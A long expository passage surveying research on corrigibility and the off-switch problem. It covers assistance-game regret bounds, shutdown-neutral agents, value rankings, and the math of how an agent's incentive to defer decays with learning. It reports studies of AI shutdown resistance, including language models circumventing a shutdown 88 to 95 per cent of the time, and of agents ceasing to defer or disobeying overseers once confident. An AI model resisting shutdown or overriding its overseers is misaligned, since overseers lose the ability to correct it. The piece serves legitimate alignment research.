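Russell also co-wrote *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a person and an assistant can learn to work well together. It studies a game that lasts T rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

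They measure the pair's success by its assistance regret:

Assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

The human's policy maps each preference to an action, and the assistant's policy maps each human action to a response. The best fixed pair of policies is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most reward over the whole sequence of preferences. α sets how much of that reward the human and assistant have to match.

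Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, and regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. In the long run the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows only as T^(1/2), and making the average shortfall ten times smaller takes only 100 times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger percentage with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised solution, which most complexity theorists doubt.

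The method relies on the assistant adapting to the human, who rarely changes how she signals. This gives the assistant time to learn by trial and error which response to each signal earns the most reward.

This supports the defenders' belief that learning can make an assistant more useful even when its user's preferences keep changing. But the theorem is about how well the pair performs, not whether the assistant obeys. The game has no off switch, and an assistant could ignore an instruction and still meet the guarantee if the total reward were high enough.

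The setting is also easier than the off-switch game because the assistant sees the reward after every round, while the agent in the off-switch game cannot see how much its action is worth to the human. The human has to follow the algorithm too, which real users won't do. And because her preference can change from round to round, the assistant can keep learning from her latest action, but the critics are worried about an agent that has nothing more to learn from her.

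The theorem also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can happen otherwise in a game where the assistant has to name the human's preference. Suppose there are three possible preferences and the human has only two signals. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. An adversary who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can keep the players from being right more than half the time, so they score at least a sixth of a point per round less than that pair would have, however long they play. No such adversary chooses people's preferences, but an assistant can influence them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as an open problem how to ensure AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

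### Knowing when the agent has learned enough

The benign outcome is reassuring only if the designers can distinguish it from one in which Robbie stops asking because he is confident but wrong. Suppose a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, but Robbie believes it is worth 25. In the paperclip game he would still make 90 staples, which is the right choice, so the error might go unnoticed until someone offers him 20 paperclips for 5 staples. He would accept, because he values the paperclips at $5.00 and the staples at $3.75. Harriet would lose $2.00, because to her the paperclips are worth $2.40 and the staples $4.40.

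Designers could respond by letting the agent learn as much as possible before release and inspecting the preferences it has learned. The agent would still have some uncertainty at release, because the designers are unlikely to have taught it everything. This approach seems sensible and is easiest with an agent that stores its beliefs as an explicit distribution over θ. But an inspector has to know what to look for, and may be no more likely than the designers were to think of the colour of the sky.

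Shah suggests that the agent's model of people may not have to be completely right at the start, since an uncertain agent accepts shutdown and people could correct mistakes as they come up, though he is not sure this is enough. People would have to notice the mistakes while the agent still accepts correction. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* notes that the agent would need a pretty good grasp of the true utility function by the time it has stopped learning much. One reply in the discussion is that the grasp needn't be perfect, since a household robot is fine if it cleans fairly regularly, even if it never finds the best schedule. That is a fair answer for cleaning, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

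### Whether correction is only information

In the off-switch game, a press of the switch is useful to the agent because it reveals something about Harriet's preferences. Designers also want a switch in case they built the agent badly. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, his review of Russell's book, Alex Turner objects that the approach needs many components to be right enough. For example, the agent has to locate Harriet in its model of the world, and designers must somehow point to her before that model exists. If they point slightly wrong, the agent will work out the "preferences" of something that isn't quite a person. Turner also doubts that Russell has answered the case where the agent works out everything Harriet would do and then no longer lets her correct it, though he allows that this may be fine for someone really confident that her true preferences can be extracted from her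 behaviour.

Defenders can answer that whatever people value about being in charge is itself a preference, which a good learner would learn. Russell makes a similar point about Harriet, who wants to climb Everest. Robbie shouldn't just carry her to the summit, because she values the challenge, and he may have to accept her right to run an appreciable risk of death. In the same way, Harriet might want to be able to switch Robbie off even when she is wrong to do it. If Robbie had learned this, he would let her, even if he were sure of everything else.

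Christiano thinks it plausible that AI systems could learn to be corrigible in roughly this way, and that fully updated deference would then not be a big problem. But he isn't convinced that uncertainty about the reward would be the reason. If Robbie lets Harriet switch him off because he knows she wants that power, his deference depends on having learned that one preference correctly, and no longer on being uncertain. If he hasn't learned it, her pressing the switch may not be enough to teach him.

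## The case for resting deference on something other than uncertainty

Robbie would still know that Harriet wants to be able to switch him off, whatever he learned about her taste in hotels. Several researchers want to give agents a reason like this for accepting correction, one that doesn't disappear as the agent learns.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) explains why an agent that has finished learning might need a reason to defer other than uncertainty. An agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, benefits whenever people become less likely to override it. Clark argues that this holds even if the goal is human welfare, correctly specified. The few people who can override the agent are a tiny share of everyone whose welfare it counts, so manipulating them would do little harm by its own measure. The incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain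 about its goal, provided the conditions of the off-switch game hold. An agent that learns after release could therefore move from the safe case to the dangerous one as its uncertainty shrinks.

### Predicting that the overseer wants control

Christiano described an alternative in a 2017 post, also called *Corrigibility*. His agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it stay under her control. When she presses the off button, it turns off because that is what she wants. It doesn't have to treat the press as evidence about her other preferences, and its designers don't have to balance one reward against another. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with each action it considers. A plan to deceive her or disable the button would score badly because she would object to it.

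This agent does not need an accurate model of everything its overseer cares about. Predicting that a person wants her robot to turn off when she presses the button is much easier than predicting how she would weigh length of life against quality of life. Christiano also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise one that does, and he expects more capable agents to make fewer mistakes about what their overseers want. He argues that in an assistance game, a slight error in how the agent infers people's values could make it their adversary. The agent he proposes may also misunderstand its overseer's preferences, but it knows that she would like it to understand them better, so it helps her correct it.

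This mechanism depends on a belief about a person, so evidence can still affect it. Suppose Harriet approves 200 hotel bookings in a row without reading them. Robbie could reasonably conclude that she would rather he stopped asking about hotels. But he shouldn't conclude that she wouldn't mind being overruled, because her approvals are almost no evidence of how she would react if he ignored a refusal.

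Christiano concedes that an agent that learns to be corrigible may fail in situations unlike its training. He suggests adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the system fail and train it on those. Yudkowsky worries that a system that seems corrigible while it is less intelligent than people could reconsider the principle of corrigibility once it is more intelligent, and do something extreme. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, and would not be a principle that it examines. That is a prediction about what training produces, and it could be wrong.

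### No preference about when shutdown comes

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that don't care how long they run. A trajectory is the course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. The proposed agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it prefers making five paperclips before a noon shutdown to making four, but has no preference between making four before a noon shutdown and making nine before an evening one. Preferring an option here means always choosing it, and having no preference means choosing at random.

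Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between coffee and tea will take the coffee if it comes with a dollar, but someone with a gap in their preferences may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. If an agent has this kind of gap between shutting down and staying on, the extra paperclips from a longer run don't make it prefer to stay on.

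Outside simple examples, no action lets an agent be certain how long it will run. It can only make an early or late shutdown more likely. Thornley argues that an agent with these gaps in its preferences will never give anything up to shift those odds, a property he calls Neutrality. He compares the agent to a customer who wins a free ice cream and has the flavour chosen by a spinning wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

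In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices within each column and allows shutdown, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. The same reasoning applies whenever resistance uses resources the agent could have spent on its goal, and Thornley thinks it almost always does.

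A neutral agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down, but it doesn't have to believe this. Thornley's agent can know exactly how to prevent a shutdown and still be unwilling to give up even one paperclip to do so. If designers instead gave an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible, it might discover the truth during deployment.

There are exceptions. If the agent resists and is still running later, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful and can make ten more paperclips instead of two. Resisting then looks better if shutdown comes late but worse if it comes early, so Neutrality no longer determines what the agent chooses. Thornley expects such cases to matter less as the agent gains experience. Once it has a firm estimate of its own power, it learns little from surviving, but resisting still uses up resources. If he is right, learning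 during deployment should make this agent easier to shut down.

It is less clear that an agent would keep its incomplete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with such preferences follow strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards than other available ones. Petersen (2023) disputes this with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley notes that neutral agents break a standard axiom of expected utility theory, so a series of trades might leave them worse off. To avoid this, an agent might rewrite its own preferences. Thornley expects that to be difficult and to take considerable resources, and thinks a neutral agent would do it in the way that uses the fewest. Since the agent would not spend extra resources on hiding the attempt, people would probably notice and could shut it down.

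### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an agent five separate value functions. In order of priority, they reward the agent for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. Nayebi chooses the weights so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

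Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. The deference function gives +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting alone or switching off unasked. Waiting therefore gains 2 × 10 = 20 on deference. By not waiting, the agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, caution and the task, so it waits.

None of these numbers depends on what the agent has yet to learn. A Robbie who is certain that Harriet wants the hotel still proposes the booking and waits. Nayebi proves this for a single decision, whatever information each side has and even if the human makes mistakes. He then extends the result to longer games and to agents that create other agents. But deference alone doesn't make the agent beneficial. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever letting it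 continue looks worse than stopping it, and that stopping it is not itself harmful.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also puts shutdown first, but with a stricter ranking. Ordinary utilities are "Archimedean", meaning that enough small gains can outweigh any fixed loss. The paper drops this property, so that no amount of task success can compensate for evading a shutdown instruction. Nayebi's finite weights work only because the task reward has a limit. If the task in the example were worth between −2 and 2, the possible gain from not waiting would rise to 21, and the agent might act alone.

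Benavoli and colleagues treat the ranking as an addition to uncertainty, not a replacement for it. They prove that if the human sometimes chooses badly, the agent will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. They also call for incomplete preferences, but they mean the human's, whereas Thornley means the agent's. Someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes she can always rank her options will mistake this for irrationality, and so may give her decisions too little weight.

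Combining them would give an agent two separate reasons to accept human control. As it learned what people wanted, it might have less reason to propose actions and wait for approval. But it would still have to stop when told to, because the shutdown instruction would outrank the task however much the agent knew.

### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* turns almost any goal into a version that accepts changes. The agent is first given the option to reject any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on disabling the off switch. Hudson then replaces the goal with one that depends only on the immediate reward for each action. That reward equals the long-run value the original goal would assign to the action if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them.

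In this illustration, the task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and the bonus for accepting updates is 0.1. The human will stop the agent if she can:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |
| Do the task and accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |

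The original and new goals both favour doing the task, but the original favours refusing to stop and the new one favours stopping if asked. If the agent later learns that the task is worth 50, the reward for doing it becomes 50 if the agent rejects updates and 50.1 if it accepts them, so accepting is still better. Hudson points out that the agent's estimates can even be badly wrong, as long as it uses the same estimate in both rewards.

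The construction requires a channel through which people can send updates and the agent can reject them without penalty. Interfering with that channel must carry some penalty, and the original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself. Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals. Agents trained with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. An agent that accepts every update can still do permanent damage before anyone sends one.

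### What these safeguards cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the case for such measures is as strong as their designers suppose. One common argument is that agents would resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad answers that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these could outweigh the advantage of staying on. To show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to catastrophe, one would have to show that the agents cared little about anything the catastrophe would destroy.

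Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which drops something disgusting when told to, although it would rather eat it. An agent could likewise prefer to carry on and still prefer to stop once someone asks. An earlier theorem of Thornley's has a bleaker conclusion, but it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button, only about what happens as a result. If Thorstad is right, an agent whose incentive to defer falls to zero loses one reason to accept correction without necessarily gaining a reason to resist it.

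Thorstad's other complaint is that the proposed solutions impose a high "safety tax", making agents perform worse. Thornley's own example shows that the loss can be large. An agent can work, which earns its user $1 and carries a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal, which earns $2 and carries a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Working therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft.

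*Towards shutdownable agents* (2026) reports results from training agents along Thornley's lines. The method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, so it learns to vary the length while doing as well as it can within each. In new tests, game-playing agents trained this way collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the coins available to them than agents trained with an ordinary reward. However, this measure leaves out the loss in Thornley's example, because it counts only the coins available within the length the agent chose. An agent's score therefore doesn't fall when it chooses a short trajectory, even if a long one would have brought in more coins.

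Nayebi's agent has a different drawback, because it proposes every action and waits for a reply, however obvious the answer. An assistance-game agent becomes more convenient as it learns what it can safely do without asking, whereas Nayebi's agent keeps asking so that its deference doesn't fade. Harriet might accept constant requests for approval from a system that runs a power station, but probably not from one that books her hotels.

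### When training changes the mechanism

Thornley, Nayebi and Hudson each make the agent's acceptance of correction depend on something other than its beliefs about what people want. If Robbie notes in his memory that Harriet dislikes expensive hotels, his beliefs change, but his lack of preference about shutdown, the rank he gives to deference and his bonus for accepting updates stay the same.

Weight updates can change these too, because a trained model may store its knowledge and its dispositions in the same weights. *Towards shutdownable agents* also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. In 500 new prompts, the models could accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time to make a later shutdown more likely. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. That is a large effect from one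 pass through a small set of prompts, although Neutrality would require a probability of zero.

If so little training can weaken a model's preference for later shutdown, a similar amount of other training might restore it. Many developers would keep training a deployed agent to maximise its total score on real tasks. In the coin-collecting games, an agent that maximises its total always chooses the longer run when that run offers more coins, which is the preference that Thornley's method removes. Continued training could therefore restore this preference without anyone intending it.

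Hudson's method might hold up better if developers kept using the transformed reward, because every action would then earn a bonus for accepting updates. Training on an ordinary reward would not reinforce accepting them. Weight updates would not change Nayebi's value functions if these were fixed code, nor would they change the small, verified shutdown module that Carey considered. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns the functions instead, its probability of failing to defer, lying or causing an avoidable impact is at most a constant times its error. That error combines how far the learned values are from the intended ones with how far the agent's plans fall short of the best available. Further training could increase either part, so developers would need to measure both again after each update.

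Nayebi also penalises the agent for changing its own values. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so it discourages the agent from blocking a change that people were going to make. But the penalty can't stop a developer's training run from altering the agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although an efficient randomised test can check for violations over a limited number of steps.

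Even with fixed weights, whether a language model accepts shutdown can depend heavily on its context. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad takes such results to suggest that clearer instructions solve much of the problem. They also mean that a few sentences can change whether a model accepts shutdown, and an agent that works for weeks will read much text that its designers did not write.

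## How fast the incentive to defer falls as evidence accumulates

Safeguards like Thornley's and Nayebi's matter most if the incentive to defer that comes from uncertainty disappears early in an agent's deployment. The off-switch game is simple enough that we can calculate when that would happen.

### One action, observed many times

Suppose Robbie could reorder Harriet's groceries without asking her. He doesn't know what the order is worth to her, U, but his belief about it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation s. Because the mean is positive, he would place the order if he had to decide alone. Asking a rational Harriet therefore helps only when U is negative, by sparing her an order she doesn't want, and Δ is the average harm avoided:

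Δ = E[max(−U, 0)] = s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(−1/s) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of −1/s, which is also the probability that the order would do harm.

Let s start at 2. Robbie then picks up evidence from Harriet's remarks and from what she throws away. Each observation equals U plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, so it tells him as much as his prior did, and after n observations s is 2/√(n + 1). If the observations average 1, his mean stays at 1 and only his uncertainty changes:

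| Observations | s | Probability of harm | Δ | Highest error rate at which he still defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 63 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 0.0002% |

The last column is for a Harriet who sometimes gives the wrong answer, a case taken up below.

After 63 observations, s has shrunk by a factor of 8, but Δ has shrunk by a factor of about 220,000. Δ falls much faster because it depends only on the part of the bell curve below zero, and zero goes from 0.5 to 4 standard deviations below the mean.

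The value of asking falls so quickly that any fixed cost of asking soon exceeds it. If answering costs Harriet 0.01, one per cent of the order's average worth, Robbie should stop asking after 11 observations. If answering costs a hundredth of that, he should stop after 37. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) proves a general result of this kind for decisions with finitely many possible states and actions. The value of one more signal eventually falls exponentially with the number already received, so the number of signals worth buying grows only logarithmically as their price falls. Making it easier for Harriet to answer would therefore keep Robbie asking for only a little longer.

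### Where the fall is slower

The table is for an action that turns out to be clearly good. Δ shrinks more slowly when the action is borderline. If Robbie's mean were 0.25 throughout, Δ after 63 observations would be 0.021, more than ten thousand times the figure in the table. If his mean were exactly zero, Δ would shrink only in proportion to s and would still be 0.1.

Before seeing any evidence, Robbie doesn't know which kind of action he is dealing with, so he has to average over everything the observations might show. His expected Δ is 0.093 after 3 observations, 0.022 after 15 and 0.0055 after 63. It falls roughly fourfold each time the evidence quadruples, which is much slower than exponential decay. These averages are much higher than the figures in the table because they include cases where the order proves borderline. Moscarini and Smith's result doesn't apply here because the possible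 values of U run continuously through zero.

Evidence can also raise Δ. Suppose that after three observations Robbie sees a reaction of −4. His mean drops from 1 to 0, and Δ rises from 0.083 to 0.36. But he can't expect a rise in advance, because new evidence leaves his estimate of what waiting is worth unchanged on average, while by Good's theorem it raises what he can expect to achieve alone. So Δ falls, on average, by exactly as much as the evidence improves the choices he would make without Harriet.

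Both sides of the dispute over fully updated deference can find support in this. The incentive to defer does disappear, after a few dozen observations for routine decisions. But it disappears fastest for the decisions where Harriet's answer is easiest to predict.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever is at stake. She sometimes blocks a good order and sometimes allows a bad one, so waiting is worth

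(1 − ε)·E[max(U, 0)] − ε·E[max(−U, 0)]

Subtracting what Robbie would get by acting at once leaves

Δ = E[max(−U, 0)] − ε·E|U|

where E|U| is the average size of the gain or loss at stake. Robbie should defer only while ε is below E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|. That ratio is the last column of the table. The average stake stays between 1 and 1.8, so the error rate he can accept falls almost as fast as the Δ for a rational Harriet. At the start he should defer to her even if she is wrong one time in five. After 15 observations she can be wrong at most once in about 240 answers, and after 63 at most once in about 560,000. Few people answer routine questions that reliably.

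Neth's hotel booking example provides a check on the formula. The booking's value lies anywhere between −10 and 90. There is a 10 per cent chance of a loss averaging 5, so the average harm avoided is 0.5. The average stake is 0.9 × 45 + 0.5 = 41. The ratio is therefore 1.2 per cent, which matches Neth's figure. In Russell's original version, with values from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 8/26, or 31 per cent. Robbie would therefore become about 25 times less tolerant of mistakes if its belief shifted from Russell's range to Neth's.

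### Neth's objections

One of Neth's two objections to the off-switch game is that people's signals can mislead. A more reliable communication channel wouldn't fix this, because Harriet, the human, may lie about what she wants, perhaps even to herself. Designers could try to make Robbie, the robot, assume that her answers are always right, but Neth doubts that this would work, because an agent with such a naive view of people would do badly at many useful tasks and at games like Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. If Neth is right, designers can't rely on a low error rate to preserve deference, because however low the rate is, further learning can make Robbie confident enough to stop deferring.

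The other objection is that an agent may not value learning, because the conditions of Good's theorem can fail. Neth argues that an advanced agent should doubt that it will always update by Bayes's rule, since it is a physical system that can go wrong, and that any such doubt creates some situation in which it should turn down free information. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, and dislikes ambiguity, can also have reason to turn down free information. These problems don't depend on how much the agent has learned about Harriet, but when it has less to gain from her answer, a weaker reluctance would be enough to stop it from asking.

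Neth's distinction between deferring and learning starts to matter at the error rate just calculated. Below that rate, her refusal would lead Robbie to expect the booking to be bad on balance, so he would drop the plan even if he were free to ignore her. Above it, he would still expect the booking to please her after she refused, so he no longer defers.

That point depends on his prior, and Neth considers this a serious problem for the whole approach. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If an agent's willingness to be switched off depends on its prior over those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

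### Which mistakes matter

Harriet may be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the agent's best move for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They found that it depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's error rate in each case. An agent choosing between acting and asking should act without asking if

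P(good) × P(she refuses | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she refuses | bad) × average loss

The rule includes only Harriet's refusals because asking and acting lead to different results only when she says no. The left side is the value lost through her mistaken refusals, and the right side is the harm prevented by her correct ones.

In Neth's hotel example, the left side is 40.5 times the overseer's rate of mistaken refusals, and the right side is 0.5 times her rate of correct ones. If she refuses every bad booking, Robbie should ask as long as she wrongly refuses fewer than 1.2 per cent of good ones. If she catches only half of the bad bookings, that limit drops to 0.6 per cent. But if she never refuses a good booking, he can never do better by going ahead without her, even if she approves nearly everything. Approving requests without reading them therefore removes most of the benefit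 of asking, but only accidental presses of the switch can make asking harmful.

Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility, so that their analysis stays within standard game theory. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive and object that the agent never learns about her preferences. The counterintuitive psychology doesn't affect the rule, which uses only the probability of each mistake. The lack of learning matters more here because learning would change the numbers in the rule.

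### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

People are more likely to choose badly when little depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisily rational human, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how unreliable the human is. She becomes fully rational as β approaches zero, and her choices become random as it grows. At β = 0.1, she wrongly refuses an action worth 0.1 about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth 1 only about once in 22,000 times.

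Their second theorem applies when the agent's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess, either by switching it off when μ is positive or by letting it go ahead when μ is negative, and Pr(C) is the probability of that event. The last term, |μ|·Pr(C), is what the agent would lose on average if these corrections happened at random. The other term is what the agent gains because the corrections aren't random. In that term, π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action if it is slightly better. E[π′(U)] averages this slope over the agent's belief. If the average slope is negative, so that the human tends to block better actions, the agent should never defer.

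The theorem also covers a fully rational human, whose probability of allowing the action jumps from 0 to 1 where U crosses zero. The formula then becomes the one used for the table. With s = 2, the gain from corrections is 0.704 and the loss would be 0.309 if they were random, so the incentive to defer is 0.396. After 15 observations, the gain is 0.0270 and the loss 0.0228, so the incentive is 0.0042. Both terms shrink, and the loss becomes a larger fraction of the gain.

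When the agent is certain, σ is zero and the first term disappears, leaving −|μ|·Pr(C), which can't be positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that is certain has a reason to avoid deferring unless the human is rational. If U is known to be 1 and Harriet wrongly refuses one time in a hundred, deferring lowers expected utility by 0.01 per decision. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

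Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary between deferring and acting alone for a noisily rational human. The agent defers only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

For the four rows of the table, the largest β that Robbie can accept is 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.031, respectively. This limit falls in proportion to the variance, but β sits inside an exponential, so the error rate he can accept falls much faster. At β = 0.031, Harriet would wrongly refuse an action worth 1 about once in 80 trillion times. Robbie should stop deferring early even to a fairly reliable Harriet with β = 0.1. Asking her and acting alone are equally good after 19 observations, and from the 20th he should act alone. Her mistakes on orders worth close to nothing do little harm, but by then the bad orders she would catch would do little harm too.

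Agrawal and colleagues also show that a small change can stop an agent near this boundary from deferring. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager, with β = 1, oversees both. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. Since 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, each would wait for the manager's approval if the other campaign were off. Waiting would be worth 0.49, and launching at once 0.48. But the campaigns share a budget, and if an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Both agents therefore launch without asking. A learning agent passes through this narrow margin before it would act alone anyway, and while it is there, it can stop deferring even if nothing in its own task changes.

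### An agent that learns from choices

In the calculations so far, the agent's uncertainty is simply a number. The signalling-game paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon derives it from actual preference learning. A human sends the agent a set of her past choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The agent uses them to estimate how much she likes each recipe, and then has a new recipe to suggest. It can make the new one at once, stick with her current one, or propose the change and let her decide. The results match those of the original game:

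| | Agent still uncertain | Agent certain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is always best | Deferring ties with the best alternative |
| Human who makes random errors | Depends on the size of each | Deferring is never best |

If communication reduces utility, the upper right cell changes. An agent that is certain then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would lose utility to get an answer it already knows. An uncertain agent defers if the value of her answer exceeds that loss.

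The agent can lose its incentive to defer even though it can never fully recover the human's utility function. Her choices show only which recipe she prefers, not by how much. But the agent needs only their order to decide whether to switch recipes, and once it is sure of that order, it learns nothing new from her approval.

The incentive to defer also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. The paper also considers a human who chooses correctly unless two options are so close in value that she can't tell them apart. An agent that is certain of her preferences loses by deferring to her only when the options are that close. This suggests that certainty is the smallest obstacle to deference where a wrong decision would do the most harm, provided that people judge large differences reliably.

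Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations, in each of which an agent received 30 noisy choices and estimated the human's utility in four ways. One method kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and an agent using it never deferred. The other three methods kept track of the remaining uncertainty and led to similar decisions. An agent can therefore lose the incentive to defer without learning much, if its designers have it ignore its uncertainty and act on its best guess. Because every simulated agent received 30 choices, the experiment doesn't show how deference declines with experience, and the authors leave repeated interactions to future work.

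### Obedience over many rounds

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that keeps learning. In each round, a human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or picks another. Ten features describe each action, such as how fast or how expensive it is, and the human's preferences give each feature a weight. Only the human knows these weights. She is noisily rational, with β = 2, so she usually orders a good action but not always the best one. The robot treats every order as evidence about the weights and takes whichever action is best under its current estimate.

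Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, this robot hears the human's order and can still ignore it. Milli and colleagues define its obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it earns over a robot that always obeys. As the robot learned, its obedience fell and its advantage rose, until it followed orders only when they were optimal. They also proved that this happens whenever the robot's estimate settles on the true weights. A less rational human gives noisier orders, so the robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more by disobeying her.

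The robot's initial obedience depends on how it estimates the weights. If it uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable, and those weights are bounded, it follows her first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one. A robot that averages over its full posterior earns the most reward, but it may disobey even the first order if its prior favors a different action strongly enough.

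If the human is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys, however much it learns, because her orders always match what a fully informed robot would choose. So obedience can stay at 100 per cent while the incentive to defer falls to zero. In this model, obedience falls when the robot has learned a great deal and the human still makes mistakes.

The fall in obedience does the human no harm in these simulations. In every round, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and carrying out the orders it ignores would have left her worse off. This is good evidence that disobedience alone is a poor measure of danger. But the robot has the right list of features and the right model of her mistakes, and her preferences never change. A robot whose list is missing some of what she cares about can disobey more than it should and do worse than one that always obeys.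 The rounds are also independent and the game has no off switch to disable, so a bad decision loses only one round's reward and can't prevent her from correcting the robot later. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now their designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

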